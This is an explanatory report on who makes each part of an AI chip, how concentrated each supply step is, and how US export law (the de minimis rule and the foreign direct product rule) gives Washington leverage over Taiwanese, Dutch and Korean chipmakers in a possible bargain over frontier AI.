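# US-origin content and the foreign direct product rule: American leverage over allied chipmakers in a bargain over frontier AI

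## Who supplies what in an AI chip, and what the bargain is about

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does the parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. No country makes one alone. American firms design most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, South Korean firms supply most of the memory, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. These foreign firms all rely on American software, tools and components, and the US government uses that reliance to restrict what they may sell, and to whom, under its export control law.

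The United States and its allies thus depend on each other for chips, which would matter a good deal if they came to bargain over frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models and the computing power needed to train and run them. The allies here are Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Taiwan has no defence treaty with the United States, but it belongs in the group where chips are concerned. What each of them could win or lose depends first on who does what in making a chip.

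### From design to data centre

Nvidia, a Californian company, has about 86 per cent of the market for accelerators, according to Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration at each layer of the AI industry. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) traces such a chip through the whole supply chain, where other companies handle most of the stages.

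Nvidia's engineers decide the chip's architecture. They need electronic design automation (EDA) software to turn it into a layout of billions of transistors and to check the design. Three firms sell most of this software: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, which belongs to a German group. TrendForce's *China Revenue at Risk as U.S. Curbs Slam EDA Giants* (2025) puts their 2024 market shares at 31, 30 and 13 per cent. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts their combined share at more than 85 per cent, so TrendForce's total of 74 per cent may well be too low. Marciniak points out that changing supplier is hard because a designer has to qualify the software, the libraries of ready-made circuits and the factory's process specifications together. Google, Amazon and Microsoft compete with Nvidia by designing accelerators for their own use, but they are American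 too.

The finished design goes to a factory, or fab, which gets most of its machines from outside suppliers. Lithography machines print the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, using deep ultraviolet light (DUV) for older chips and extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) for the newest. ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. It was also the largest equipment maker of 2025, with revenue of $27.5 billion, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*. Deposition machines lay thin films on the wafer, etching machines cut the printed pattern into them, and inspection machines measure the result and look for defects. The leading makers of these machines are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, which are American, and Tokyo Electron, which is Japanese. Yole Group (2026) counts these four and ASML as the leaders of a market worth $129 billion in 2025. A fab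 needs all of these types of machine to make chips, along with service engineers and spare parts. Japan also supplies many of the wafers and much of the light-sensitive coating used in lithography.

TSMC then fabricates the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. Samsung of South Korea also runs leading-edge fabs, and Nvidia lists both companies as its foundries. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts TSMC's share of advanced fabrication at about 90 per cent. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that some American plants have begun production with help from the CHIPS Act, the US subsidy law for chipmaking.

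A logic die is of little use for AI unless memory can supply it with data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this by stacking several memory dies and placing the stack right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it in South Korea, and Micron, an American firm, is the only other major supplier. HBM is the only step led by the allies in which an American company already has a substantial share.

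TSMC also assembles the parts, using a packaging process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). It places the logic die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Ordinary packaging cannot make the connections dense enough (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). Contract manufacturers, most of them Taiwanese, then build the packaged chips into servers, which go to data centres run by companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

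American companies design AI chips. Taiwanese companies fabricate them with Dutch, American and Japanese tools and package them with mostly Korean memory, and the finished chips go to American data centres. Neither the United States nor its allies could run this industry alone. The United States would have nobody to make most of its designs at the leading edge, and the allies would have fabs but lack design software and a full line of tools. Even together they depend on China, which by Akimitsu's figures produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some chips need.

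### How concentrated each step is

Akimitsu compares the steps using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which antitrust authorities use to measure market concentration. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. At the end of 2025, the three HBM makers had 57, 22 and 21 per cent of the market, which gives 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about 2.4 for HBM and barely more than one for packaging. Akimitsu leaves out the squares of small firms that the sources lump together, so the scores are lower bounds.

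| Step | Main suppliers | Leading share | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software (EDA) | Synopsys, Cadence (US); Siemens EDA (German-owned) | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia (US) | 86% (one firm) | not available |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | about 10,000 |
| Chipmaking equipment of all kinds | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (US); ASML (Netherlands); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | 70% (five firms) | not available |
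| Leading-edge logic fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | 92% (Taiwan) | not available |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | 57% (SK Hynix) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% | 8,100 |
| Cloud data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google (US) | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |

Akimitsu describes the chip figures as 2025 data, but some are older. The EDA score comes from TrendForce's 2024 shares. The 92 per cent for logic fabrication comes from a 2021 publication, though Epoch AI's estimate for TSMC suggests that little has changed. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC a lower share, 72.5 per cent, but this covers foundry revenue from all chips, old and new. The packaging figure is less certain because TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so any share is an outsider's estimate.

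Memory has changed the most. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), the source of the 4,174, shows SK Hynix's share falling to 50 per cent by the second quarter of 2026, with Samsung at 33 and Micron at 18. Those shares give an index of about 3,900. Kwon's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026) reports an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein that Samsung then overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. Which of the two leads hardly matters for a bargain between governments. Their joint share rose from 79 to 83 per cent between the end of 2025 and the middle of 2026.

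Because the table counts firms, it makes the American position look weaker than it is. The allied steps score 4,000 and upwards, while design software (EDA) and cloud computing score around 2,000 or less, largely because several American companies compete there. But although a foreign chip designer that loses access to Synopsys can turn to Cadence, the US government can cut it off from both. Counted by country, with Siemens EDA as German, the EDA score nearly doubles to about 3,900, and the HBM score rises to about 6,700. In the equipment row, the five firms' 70 per cent share of all sales doesn't show how many of them can supply a particular etching or inspection tool, and much of the American strength lies in these tools.

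### Leverage, counter-leverage and chokepoints

Leverage is the ability to change another party's decision through the power to harm it or withhold a benefit. Counter-leverage is the leverage that the target holds over the party trying to pressure it. In the chip industry, both come mostly from chokepoints, which are steps in a supply chain controlled by one or a few suppliers that buyers cannot soon replace.

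The last condition matters as much as the market share. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) describes a class of goods that are essential, have few substitutes and come from a market narrow enough for an adversary to cut off. In its example, Germany needed nitrate for explosives in the First World War, but the main source was Chile, and the British navy lay between them. A high Herfindahl index alone does not prove that a supplier can cut buyers off in this way, since an efficient firm may have won its customers by being better. Akimitsu replies that the index is informative here because buyers cannot bypass any of the steps. That is true of EUV machines, which only one company makes. It is less true of any one memory company, since Samsung's share of HBM revenue rose from 21 to 33 per cent in a single quarter, but more true of South Korea as a country.

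How much a chokepoint supplier can hurt buyers by raising its price depends on the input's share of the product's cost. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63 per cent of component costs in the leading American AI chips at the end of 2025, packaging 15 per cent, and logic dies 13 to 14 per cent. A 10 per cent rise in memory prices would thus add about 6 per cent to component costs, which a buyer would notice, while the same rise in packaging prices would add only 1.5 per cent. For packaging and logic dies, a refusal to supply is a much greater threat than a higher price, because making an accelerator requires both.

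Shortage makes that threat easier to use, because a supplier with more orders than it can fill can move a customer down the queue without refusing to sell. Epoch AI identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025 and memory after that, with all three HBM makers effectively sold out and the shortage likely to last through 2027. The packaging shortage has eased only partly. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) found CoWoS still short in April 2026. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines.

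The American customers also have leverage over their suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic. An HBM maker that stopped selling to these four firms would have almost no other buyers, especially since American controls in effect closed the Chinese market to it after December 2024. TSMC would lose far less by refusing to supply them with logic dies, because it makes chips for phones, PCs and networking equipment on the same production lines.

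The United States has more direct leverage over suppliers. TrendForce reports that in May 2025 the US Commerce Department told the three EDA firms that they needed a licence for sales to China, and that Synopsys suspended its sales there. Siemens also received the notice, despite having a German parent. Washington could issue a similar order against an ally's chipmaker, though that would be a far graver step.

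### The bargain

The United States might ask an ally to forgo frontier AI of its own, or to develop it only under American controls. In return, it would offer access to American models, a supply of AI chips, and protection, which for Taiwan and South Korea mainly means military protection. The ally could reply that American AI cannot grow without its fabs, memory or lithography machines, and hold out for better terms, such as guaranteed access to the best models or a say in how the United States uses them. Washington could answer that those factories depend on American software, tools and parts, and that it can restrict their supply.

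For now, the allies would be giving up the prospect of a frontier AI industry more than an existing one. Akimitsu counts 164 frontier models released in 2025, of which 79 came from Chinese organisations, 68 from American ones and 17 from the rest of the world, though these figures indicate little about quality. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses the term "AI middle power" for a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but influences AI through its market, regional standing or regulation. This definition leaves out influence through the supply of hardware, which Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea have.

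Several proposals for governing frontier AI already depend on that hold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), on verifying an international AI agreement, would have inspectors track every new AI chip from fabrication to installation and halt production at any fab where they could not. That is feasible because there are so few fabs, and it would need TSMC's cooperation from the first day. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would put the United States and China in charge but allows for adding states with "specific leverage over AI development" to the governing council. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is closest to the bargain described here. It proposes a joint frontier AI project that the United States would lead and its allies would help fund and supply. Its list of partners includes the Netherlands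 but omits Taiwan and South Korea, which together make nearly all the logic dies and most of the memory.

These are proposals, and no government has formally concluded such a bargain. Nor is there an observed case of the United States and an ally testing their leverage over frontier AI. The evidence comes from a related dispute over what ASML, TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix may sell to China. In that dispute, the allies stood to lose export revenue, and the United States asked for nothing as large as a say over the allies' own AI.

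## How American export law reaches goods made abroad

A lithography machine built in the Netherlands or a wafer etched in Taiwan can need an American export licence even if no American company takes part in the sale. This requirement comes from the Export Administration Regulations, which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. Lawyers call such control extraterritorial because it governs dealings between foreigners outside US territory.

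BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines two ways a foreign product can come under American control. Either it contains more than a set share of American content (the de minimis rule), or American technology played a part in making it (the foreign direct product rule, or FDPR). The product is then "subject to" the regulations, which means only that BIS claims jurisdiction over it. Whether a particular sale needs a licence depends on other provisions on the product, the buyer and the destination. BIS claims jurisdiction over many more goods than it requires licences for, and it can add a licence requirement later without extending its jurisdiction.

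### American content: the de minimis rule

"De minimis" is a legal term for an amount too small to matter. Controlled American content normally brings a foreign product under the regulations only if it makes up more than 25 per cent of the product's value. For a few embargoed destinations, such as Iran and North Korea, the threshold is 10 per cent. For certain products, any amount is enough.

The manufacturer counts only the American parts that would need a licence if shipped alone to the product's destination, so it has to classify each one. The same machine may therefore have a good deal of controlled content when it goes to China and hardly any when it goes to Germany. American software and know-how used to design or produce the machine don't count, because they don't travel with it. The manufacturer adds up the market prices of the controlled parts and divides the total by the market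 price of the product.

Suppose a Dutch company sells a Chinese fab a €60 million machine containing €6 million of controlled American parts, or 10 per cent of its value. The usual threshold allows up to €15 million of such parts, so the machine's American content does not bring it under American export law. The same would be true under the stricter limit for Iran, which covers only shares above 10 per cent. Another €12 million of American cables and pumps would not count towards the share if those could go to China without a licence.

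At a zero threshold, the same €6 million would put the machine under American control, and so would a single controlled part worth €100. BIS applies a zero threshold to some immersion lithography machines, the more capable kind of DUV machine, when the buyer will use them to make advanced logic chips. But the zero threshold doesn't apply if the country that first exports the machine has put it on its own control list. BIS notes that Japan did so in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024. A machine of this type shipped from the Netherlands is therefore subject to the 25 per cent test instead, and its American content is too low to meet that threshold. If the Dutch government took the machine off its list, the zero threshold would apply to the next shipment without any new American rule.

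### American technology: the foreign direct product rule

Much of what American firms contribute to chipmaking, such as etching tools and design software, never becomes part of a chip. The de minimis rule doesn't count this contribution, but the FDPR covers it, with no percentage threshold. The FDPR is a family of about a dozen rules, most of which combine three tests.

The product test concerns what the foreign item is. Some versions of the rule cover only listed goods, such as advanced AI chips, while others cover almost anything.

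The input test concerns how the manufacturer made an item. Passing it brings the item closer to American control. An item passes if it is the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that is such a direct product or has a "major component" that is one. A major component is any equipment essential to producing the item, including testing equipment. The equipment can be foreign-made, such as a Japanese tool that is a direct product of the specified American technology.

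The last test concerns where the item is going or who will use it. It is usually met only if the seller has "knowledge" that the item is bound for a particular country, company or use.

Suppose a Taiwanese fab makes a wafer of simple chips for a Chinese company. The design is Chinese, the silicon is Japanese, and the finished wafer contains nothing American, so its American share under the de minimis rule is zero. But the fab etched the wafer on a machine from Lam Research in California, and the customer is on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that may not receive controlled items without a licence. The customer's entry is marked "Footnote 1", a label BIS introduced for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company.

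The fab cannot make the wafer without an etching machine, so the machine is a major component of the plant. The machine is also the direct product of a specified kind of American technology, which satisfies the input test. The Footnote 1 version of the rule covers products of every type, including unfinished wafers, according to a note in the regulations. The fab also knows who its customer is, so it needs an American licence to deliver the wafer. It would not need one to sell the same wafer to an unlisted maker of washing machines in Germany.

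Replacing the Lam machine with a Japanese one would probably not take the fab's chips outside the rule. The fab's deposition, inspection and testing machines are also essential, and one machine built on the specified American technology is enough to keep the chips covered.

The versions that cover chipmaking equipment also apply to a machine that contains a chip from a plant with equipment based on American technology. A modern lithography machine contains many chips, and hardly any fab works without American tools, so in practice almost every machine on the list satisfies the input test. A European toolmaker that designed every American component out of its product could escape the de minimis rule but would still have to find chips from a fab with no American technology.

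### How the rule grew after 1959

Teter's 2026 article *Out of Control*, in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, traces the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to 1959. For sixty years the rule applied to products the government had identified as security risks, mostly military goods and satellites, and caused little controversy. Apart from the original national security rule, the main versions that matter for chips are more recent.

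| Version | Since | Foreign products covered | Destination or user |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 1959 | Goods controlled on national security grounds | Listed countries, including China |
| Footnote 1 | 2020 | Any | Huawei and other firms with this mark |
| Footnote 4 | 2022 | Any | Other listed firms, mainly in advanced computing |
| Supercomputer | 2022 | Any | Supercomputers in China |
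| Advanced computing | 2022 | Advanced AI chips and computers containing them | At first certain countries, worldwide since 2025 |
| Chipmaking equipment | 2024 | Certain machines, including advanced lithography | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China |
| Footnote 5 | 2024 | Many other kinds of chipmaking equipment | Listed firms, and advanced fabs in those countries |

The 2020 Huawei version of the rule was the turning point because BIS now had to show only that the buyer was on the list and that American technology had helped to make the chip, not that the chip was dangerous. BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* dates the present licence requirement to August 2020, and the requirement soon ended TSMC's production for Huawei.

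BIS then used the same design elsewhere. It announced two versions for Russia and Belarus on 24 February 2022, less than 24 hours after Russian troops crossed into Ukraine, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*. An ally could expect little warning if Washington chose to act. BIS added versions for advanced chips and supercomputers in October 2022, and its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added those for chipmaking equipment in December 2024.

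In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, the largest single extension so far, which would extend Entity List restrictions to any foreign company that listed organisations own by 50 per cent or more, directly or indirectly. Teter estimates that this would add tens of thousands of companies. BIS suspended the rule after six weeks. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025), China suspended its new export controls on rare earths in exchange. The rule's suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it to 10 January 2027.

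### Why countries with matching controls are exempt

As written, the equipment versions cover nearly every advanced lithography machine that ASML could sell to China. Exemptions for countries with similar controls of their own keep them from applying in full. In December 2024 BIS exempted the Netherlands and Japan, among others, but not South Korea or Taiwan.

The United States has practical reasons to rely on allies' own export controls. The Dutch authorities can inspect a Dutch factory and prosecute its managers far more easily than BIS can. Dutch controls also apply to a machine wherever its parts come from, so they would still work if ASML stopped using American technology. If an ally's government is willing to refuse an export licence, Washington can stop the sale without a dispute over sovereignty. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the US regulations, also discourages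 controls that the United States imposes alone.

The exemption leaves the decision to the ally's own government, which may approve a sale that BIS would have refused. This is one reason some in Congress want to tighten the arrangement through the MATCH Act, a 2026 bill that would apply American law to allied firms whose governments did not match American controls.

An ally's equipment can be exempted in two ways. A Dutch immersion machine that benefits from the exception to the zero threshold can fall outside the de minimis rule. The FDPR for chipmaking equipment instead keeps the machine under American jurisdiction but waives the licence requirement. BIS could withdraw that waiver by changing one provision, and it would already have jurisdiction over the machine. The exemption therefore gives an ally a reason to adopt controls and keep them.

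### The interim rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which deals with advanced AI chips wherever they are, took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it applies at once while BIS collects comments. In a press release, BIS (2026) unusually attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff.

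The main purpose of BIS's interim final rule on remote access is to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they cannot import. BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A seller now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022, would reach it. The requirement also applies if the data centre takes on such customers after it has bought the chips. Morrison Foerster's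 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that no de minimis threshold is available here, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by building American chips into a foreign server.

Exports of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because BIS sees a high risk that the chips will end up in China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. The Secretary of Commerce may add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

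The rule also changes what TSMC and Samsung must prove about their customers. Since January 2025, under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a fab or packaging company that exports certain logic chips has to start from the presumption that they are restricted AI chips for data centres. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, describes how this foundry presumption works in practice. It applies to logic chips from processes of 16 or 14 nanometres and below, which include many that have nothing to do with AI. Exporters could overcome it in three ways:

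- The chip's designer had American approval or authorisation.
- The foundry itself verified the chip.
- A packaging company on an American list verified that the chip had fewer than a set number of transistors, normally 30 billion.

Under the November rule, chip designers can rely only on their own approval if they are based in China, Russia or another listed country, or in one of the five newly restricted ones, or if their ultimate parent has its headquarters there. 이 explains that the rule aims to stop Chinese companies from setting up a shell firm in Southeast Asia and splitting an AI processor into smaller chips that stay under the transistor limit. It also burdens honest firms. A small Singaporean designer without approval may now need a licence to receive an ordinary chip from Samsung's foundry. Six of the 24 packaging companies on the American list are Korean, including Samsung, and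 they lose some of the business the list brought them.

BIS also names penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. They include import restrictions, new licence requirements for advanced chips, and "downgrading the country's status in the U.S. export control regime". A downgrade would affect the country's whole economy, including firms that had broken no rule. The penalties are aimed at diversion to China, and BIS does not mention a dispute with an ally over its own AI. But they show what Washington considers available against a government that won't police its companies as the United States would like.

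Finally, the rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The text remained in the regulations for the next eighteen months, and companies had to judge for themselves which parts still applied.

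One of those parts treated a data centre as a plant, advanced chips as its major components, and the weights of an AI model (the numbers that encode what the model has learned) as the product. Certain advanced models trained in Paris or Seoul on American-controlled chips would therefore have come under American export control. The November rule removes the product category on which that provision depended, but keeps another change introduced by the same rule as the provision. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) explains that the advanced computing version of the FDPR used to cover chips bound for certain groups of countries, and now covers chips bound for anywhere in the world. Washington therefore still has worldwide jurisdiction over these chips, although it has dropped the worldwide licence requirement.

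### Fines, denial orders and listing

BIS has no police in Taiwan or the Netherlands, and the regulations require its officials to follow local law as far as possible when they act abroad, so it relies on what foreign companies stand to lose if they don't comply.

Foreign companies that break the foreign direct product rule can be fined. In the best-known case, Seagate, a hard disk maker incorporated in Ireland, agreed in 2023 to pay about $300 million, the largest standalone administrative penalty in the history of the Bureau of Industry and Security. Teter explains that Seagate's factory in Singapore coated disks with machines that were themselves the direct product of controlled American technology. Most buyers could receive the finished drives without a licence, but Seagate sold them to Huawei, which could not. Wilful violations can also bring up to 20 years in prison. However, Seagate's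 large American business made it easy to penalise, so its case is a weaker guide to what would happen to a company with no property or staff within American reach.

A denial order can be worse than a fine, since it can shut a company out of trade in American-controlled goods. Putting a company on the Entity List has a similar effect, because suppliers everywhere then need a licence to sell it controlled items. For a chipmaker that needs American spare parts every month, either could cost far more than $300 million.

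BIS can also act quickly against a single company. It can inform a firm that particular foreign-made goods are subject to the regulations and need a licence, and an official may do this orally if written notice follows within two working days. Many companies never hear from BIS and comply because their customers insist. The regulations include a model certificate in which a supplier states whether its goods would fall under the FDPR. Each company in a supply chain can demand one from its own supplier, which may lose the order if it refuses to sign.

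### Three levers that are easy to confuse

The United States has three levers over allied chipmakers, which have different legal bases and harm different parties. People often use "foreign direct product rule" as shorthand for all three.

The United States can forbid an allied firm to sell to a third country, as when it restricts sales of Dutch machines or Korean memory to China. It does this mainly through the foreign direct product rule and the de minimis rule. The firm loses that market but can otherwise continue to operate.

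Washington can also cut the firm off from American parts, software and service. It hardly needs the FDPR to do this, because goods of American origin remain subject to its regulations wherever they are. It could put the firm on the Entity List or require licences for what American suppliers send it. Software makes such a cut-off quicker than it might seem, because the regulations give a key that renews access to a program the same status as the program. A firm that had been using design software legally would therefore need an American licence for its next renewal. A cut-off would threaten the firm's production for all its customers, including American ones.

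The United States can also require a licence for foreign-made chips bound for an ally's own data centres. For example, a Korean company might design an AI chip that Samsung fabricates with American tools and a data centre near Seoul installs. The chip never leaves South Korea, but the foreign direct product rule still covers it if it meets the technical limits for advanced chips, because the rule applies to destinations anywhere in the world and the regulations also cover transfers within a foreign country. No general licence requirement applies to South Korea today. The Secretary of Commerce could introduce one by adding South Korea to the list of five countries, but the stated ground for that list is the risk of diversion, which would be hard to argue for a chip that stays in the country.

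In the dispute over China, the United States has mainly used its power to restrict sales. Chip licensing would matter more in a bargain over frontier AI, because the bargain concerns what the ally may build for itself. An order about sales or data centres is only as effective as the penalty for disobeying it. Teter observes that a foreign company might simply refuse to comply if it had all the American technology it wanted and no property that the United States could reach. Few chipmakers are in that position while they depend on American service and spare parts. The power to cut off those supplies therefore supports the other two levers, which would weaken if the allies learned to do without them.

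### Whether the rules are lawful

Under international law, a state may normally regulate only its own territory and nationals. One exception is the protective principle, which lets a state regulate foreigners' conduct abroad if it is directed against the state's security. Standard examples are espionage and counterfeiting the state's currency. Teter accepts that this principle could justify a ban on selling military equipment to a hostile army, but objects to the Entity List versions of the FDPR, which can stop a foreign company from selling an old laptop or a robot vacuum cleaner to a commercial firm in China. Teter argues that if such goods were dangerous, the government would have put them on its control list.

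This argument is strongest against Footnotes 1 and 4. Teter also applies it to Footnote 5, but the text of that version covers only chipmaking equipment. The argument is weakest against the rules on advanced chips, the version that matters most for frontier AI. Those rules name the products the US considers dangerous, and Teter expects international law to defer to that judgement even when the controls apply to many buyers.

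A second objection, that the United States is not invoking security in good faith, might matter more in a bargain with an ally. A state has wide freedom to decide what its security requires, but it must do so in good faith. In a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel held in 2019 that governments may not relabel trade interests as security interests. Teter takes the suspension of the Affiliates Rule as evidence of bad faith, arguing that Washington would not have traded a rule vital to American security for rare earths. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) likewise finds that export controls increasingly serve as a foreign policy tool. But the suspension is not conclusive evidence of bad faith, since rare earths go into weapons as well as cars and a country can have good security reasons for wanting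 them. In a bargain over frontier AI, Washington could argue with some force that the bargain itself was about security.

Teter also doubts that the Export Control Reform Act allows this much. The Act covers items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", which Teter reads as jurisdiction that already existed, not whatever BIS chooses to claim. Under the Act, controls the United States imposes alone should serve specific national security and foreign policy interests, and the decision to impose them should take into account their effect on American competitiveness. American courts also try to read unclear statutes consistently with international law. However, the words "foreign policy" are a problem for Teter's argument because they give the government broader grounds for controls than security alone.

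The government answers that the danger lies in what the buyer can do with American technology, wherever the goods come from. In the November rule, BIS argues that large amounts of computing power can train models that help to develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. It bases its authority on the Act's power to list foreign persons who threaten national security or foreign policy, and to take any other necessary action that the law does not prohibit. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a federal appeals court read that last clause broadly, in the government's favor, when a Chinese textile company challenged its place on the Entity List, though the court was ruling only on a preliminary injunction. Teter thinks the court misread the statute.

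A definitive ruling is unlikely. The International Court of Justice could hear such a case only with American consent, since the United States withdrew from the court's compulsory jurisdiction in the 1980s. An ally could complain to the WTO and win before a panel, but the United States could then keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges because Washington has blocked their appointment.

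American courts offer little more. A foreign state cannot sue there without the government's consent, and the statute that implemented the WTO agreements bars private parties from suing under them. A company could argue that BIS had exceeded its powers, but it would have to show an extreme and obvious error, and a federal appeals court has compared such claims to a "Hail Mary" pass, a desperate last throw in American football. A company could also ask a court to review a penalty after BIS had imposed it, but it would first have to break the rule and risk its American supplies while the case went on. Seagate settled its case with BIS, in which $300 million was at stake.

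## The view that Washington holds the stronger hand

If no court is likely to restrain BIS, an ally that objects to American export rules has to rely on its own power to retaliate. Some writers think this power is small even for the Netherlands, home of the only company that makes EUV machines. Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, describes the Dutch position towards Washington as "asymmetry rather than shared leverage". Dylan, in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, agrees that ASML gives the Dutch government little leverage on its own. (Dylan, who writes under a first name, used to lead policy work at the UK's AI Security Institute.)

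Those who hold this view argue that every allied chokepoint depends on some American input, that American law gives BIS jurisdiction over what allied firms make with it, and that no ally has a comparable law over American firms. They add that an ally that withheld its product would ruin its own leading company first, and that if it did so anyway, Washington could widen the dispute to trade, finance and defence.

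### Structural power

Dylan's argument rests on the British political economist Susan Strange's distinction between two kinds of power. Relational power is the ability to get another party to do something it would not otherwise do, as when Germany made neutral Sweden let German troops cross its territory in 1940. Structural power is "the power to decide how things shall be done". Whoever has it shapes the framework in which others deal with each other, often without threatening anyone. For example, small insurers that wanted to pass on a large risk had to work within the structure of the London insurance market.

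Strange argued that structural power comes from control over security, production, credit and knowledge. In production, information-rich occupations tend to have the advantage because they determine what others further down the chain can make. Dylan applies this to chips. American firms lead in design and contribute to most other steps, so almost any product in the chain has some American connection that Washington can use.

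Allied firms also hold some of the knowledge, however. Dylan's own account of ASML stresses skills that engineers can learn only from experience, such as replacing the wiring around the nozzle of an EUV light source. TSMC's process specifications also limit what Nvidia can design. The allies therefore have some structural power too, by Strange's definition. The clearer American advantage is legal. *The geoeconomics of global semiconductor value chains* (Malkin and He, 2024) treats the extraterritorial reach of American law as part of the country's structural power in the chip industry.

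### Weaponised interdependence

A country is vulnerable if it depends on one foreign supplier and cannot find another. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, looked beyond such pairs of countries to whole networks, made up of nodes, such as banks, and the ties between them. In many global networks a few nodes, the hubs, have far more ties than the rest, because newcomers prefer to join well-connected nodes and many services become more useful as more people use them. Once a hub is established, a rival has to persuade many users to leave it together.

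Their main financial example is SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks arrange international payments. American and European banks set it up in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system owned by a New York competitor. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 users in more than 200 countries by 2016. Its founders wanted efficiency and had no political purpose, but governments could use the system to isolate a country's banks.

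A state can use a hub to observe what passes through it (what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect) or to shut others out (the chokepoint effect). Both require jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that can give orders to whoever runs it. The United States, for instance, could obtain data from American internet companies but lacked suitable institutions to make them cut off other countries. The theory does not apply to markets such as oil, which has so many buyers and sellers that no single point controls it.

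The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea host the hubs for lithography, leading-edge fabrication and memory, but under this theory hosting a hub does not by itself give a state leverage. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, yet the European Union's powers over finance are fragmented, and it could control SWIFT only when all member states agreed on formal sanctions, and then under American prodding. Casteels sees a similar weakness in chips, because export control is a national power under EU law and Washington can therefore deal with The Hague alone. The comparison is limited, because on Farrell and Newman's account the United States also needed its allies' agreement to use SWIFT as a chokepoint.

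Washington may also be able to use its position in one part of the chip supply chain to control another. Beaumier and Cartwright (2024), in *Cross-Network Weaponization in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, divide the chip industry into four networks: design, materials, manufacturing equipment and assembled chips. They find the United States central only in design. It accounted for 13 per cent of world trade in assembled chips in 2019, but it could still restrict who received them because the companies that made them relied on American designs and know-how. Oil sanctions work similarly, since the United States does not dominate the oil trade but can obstruct sales through its hold on international payments.

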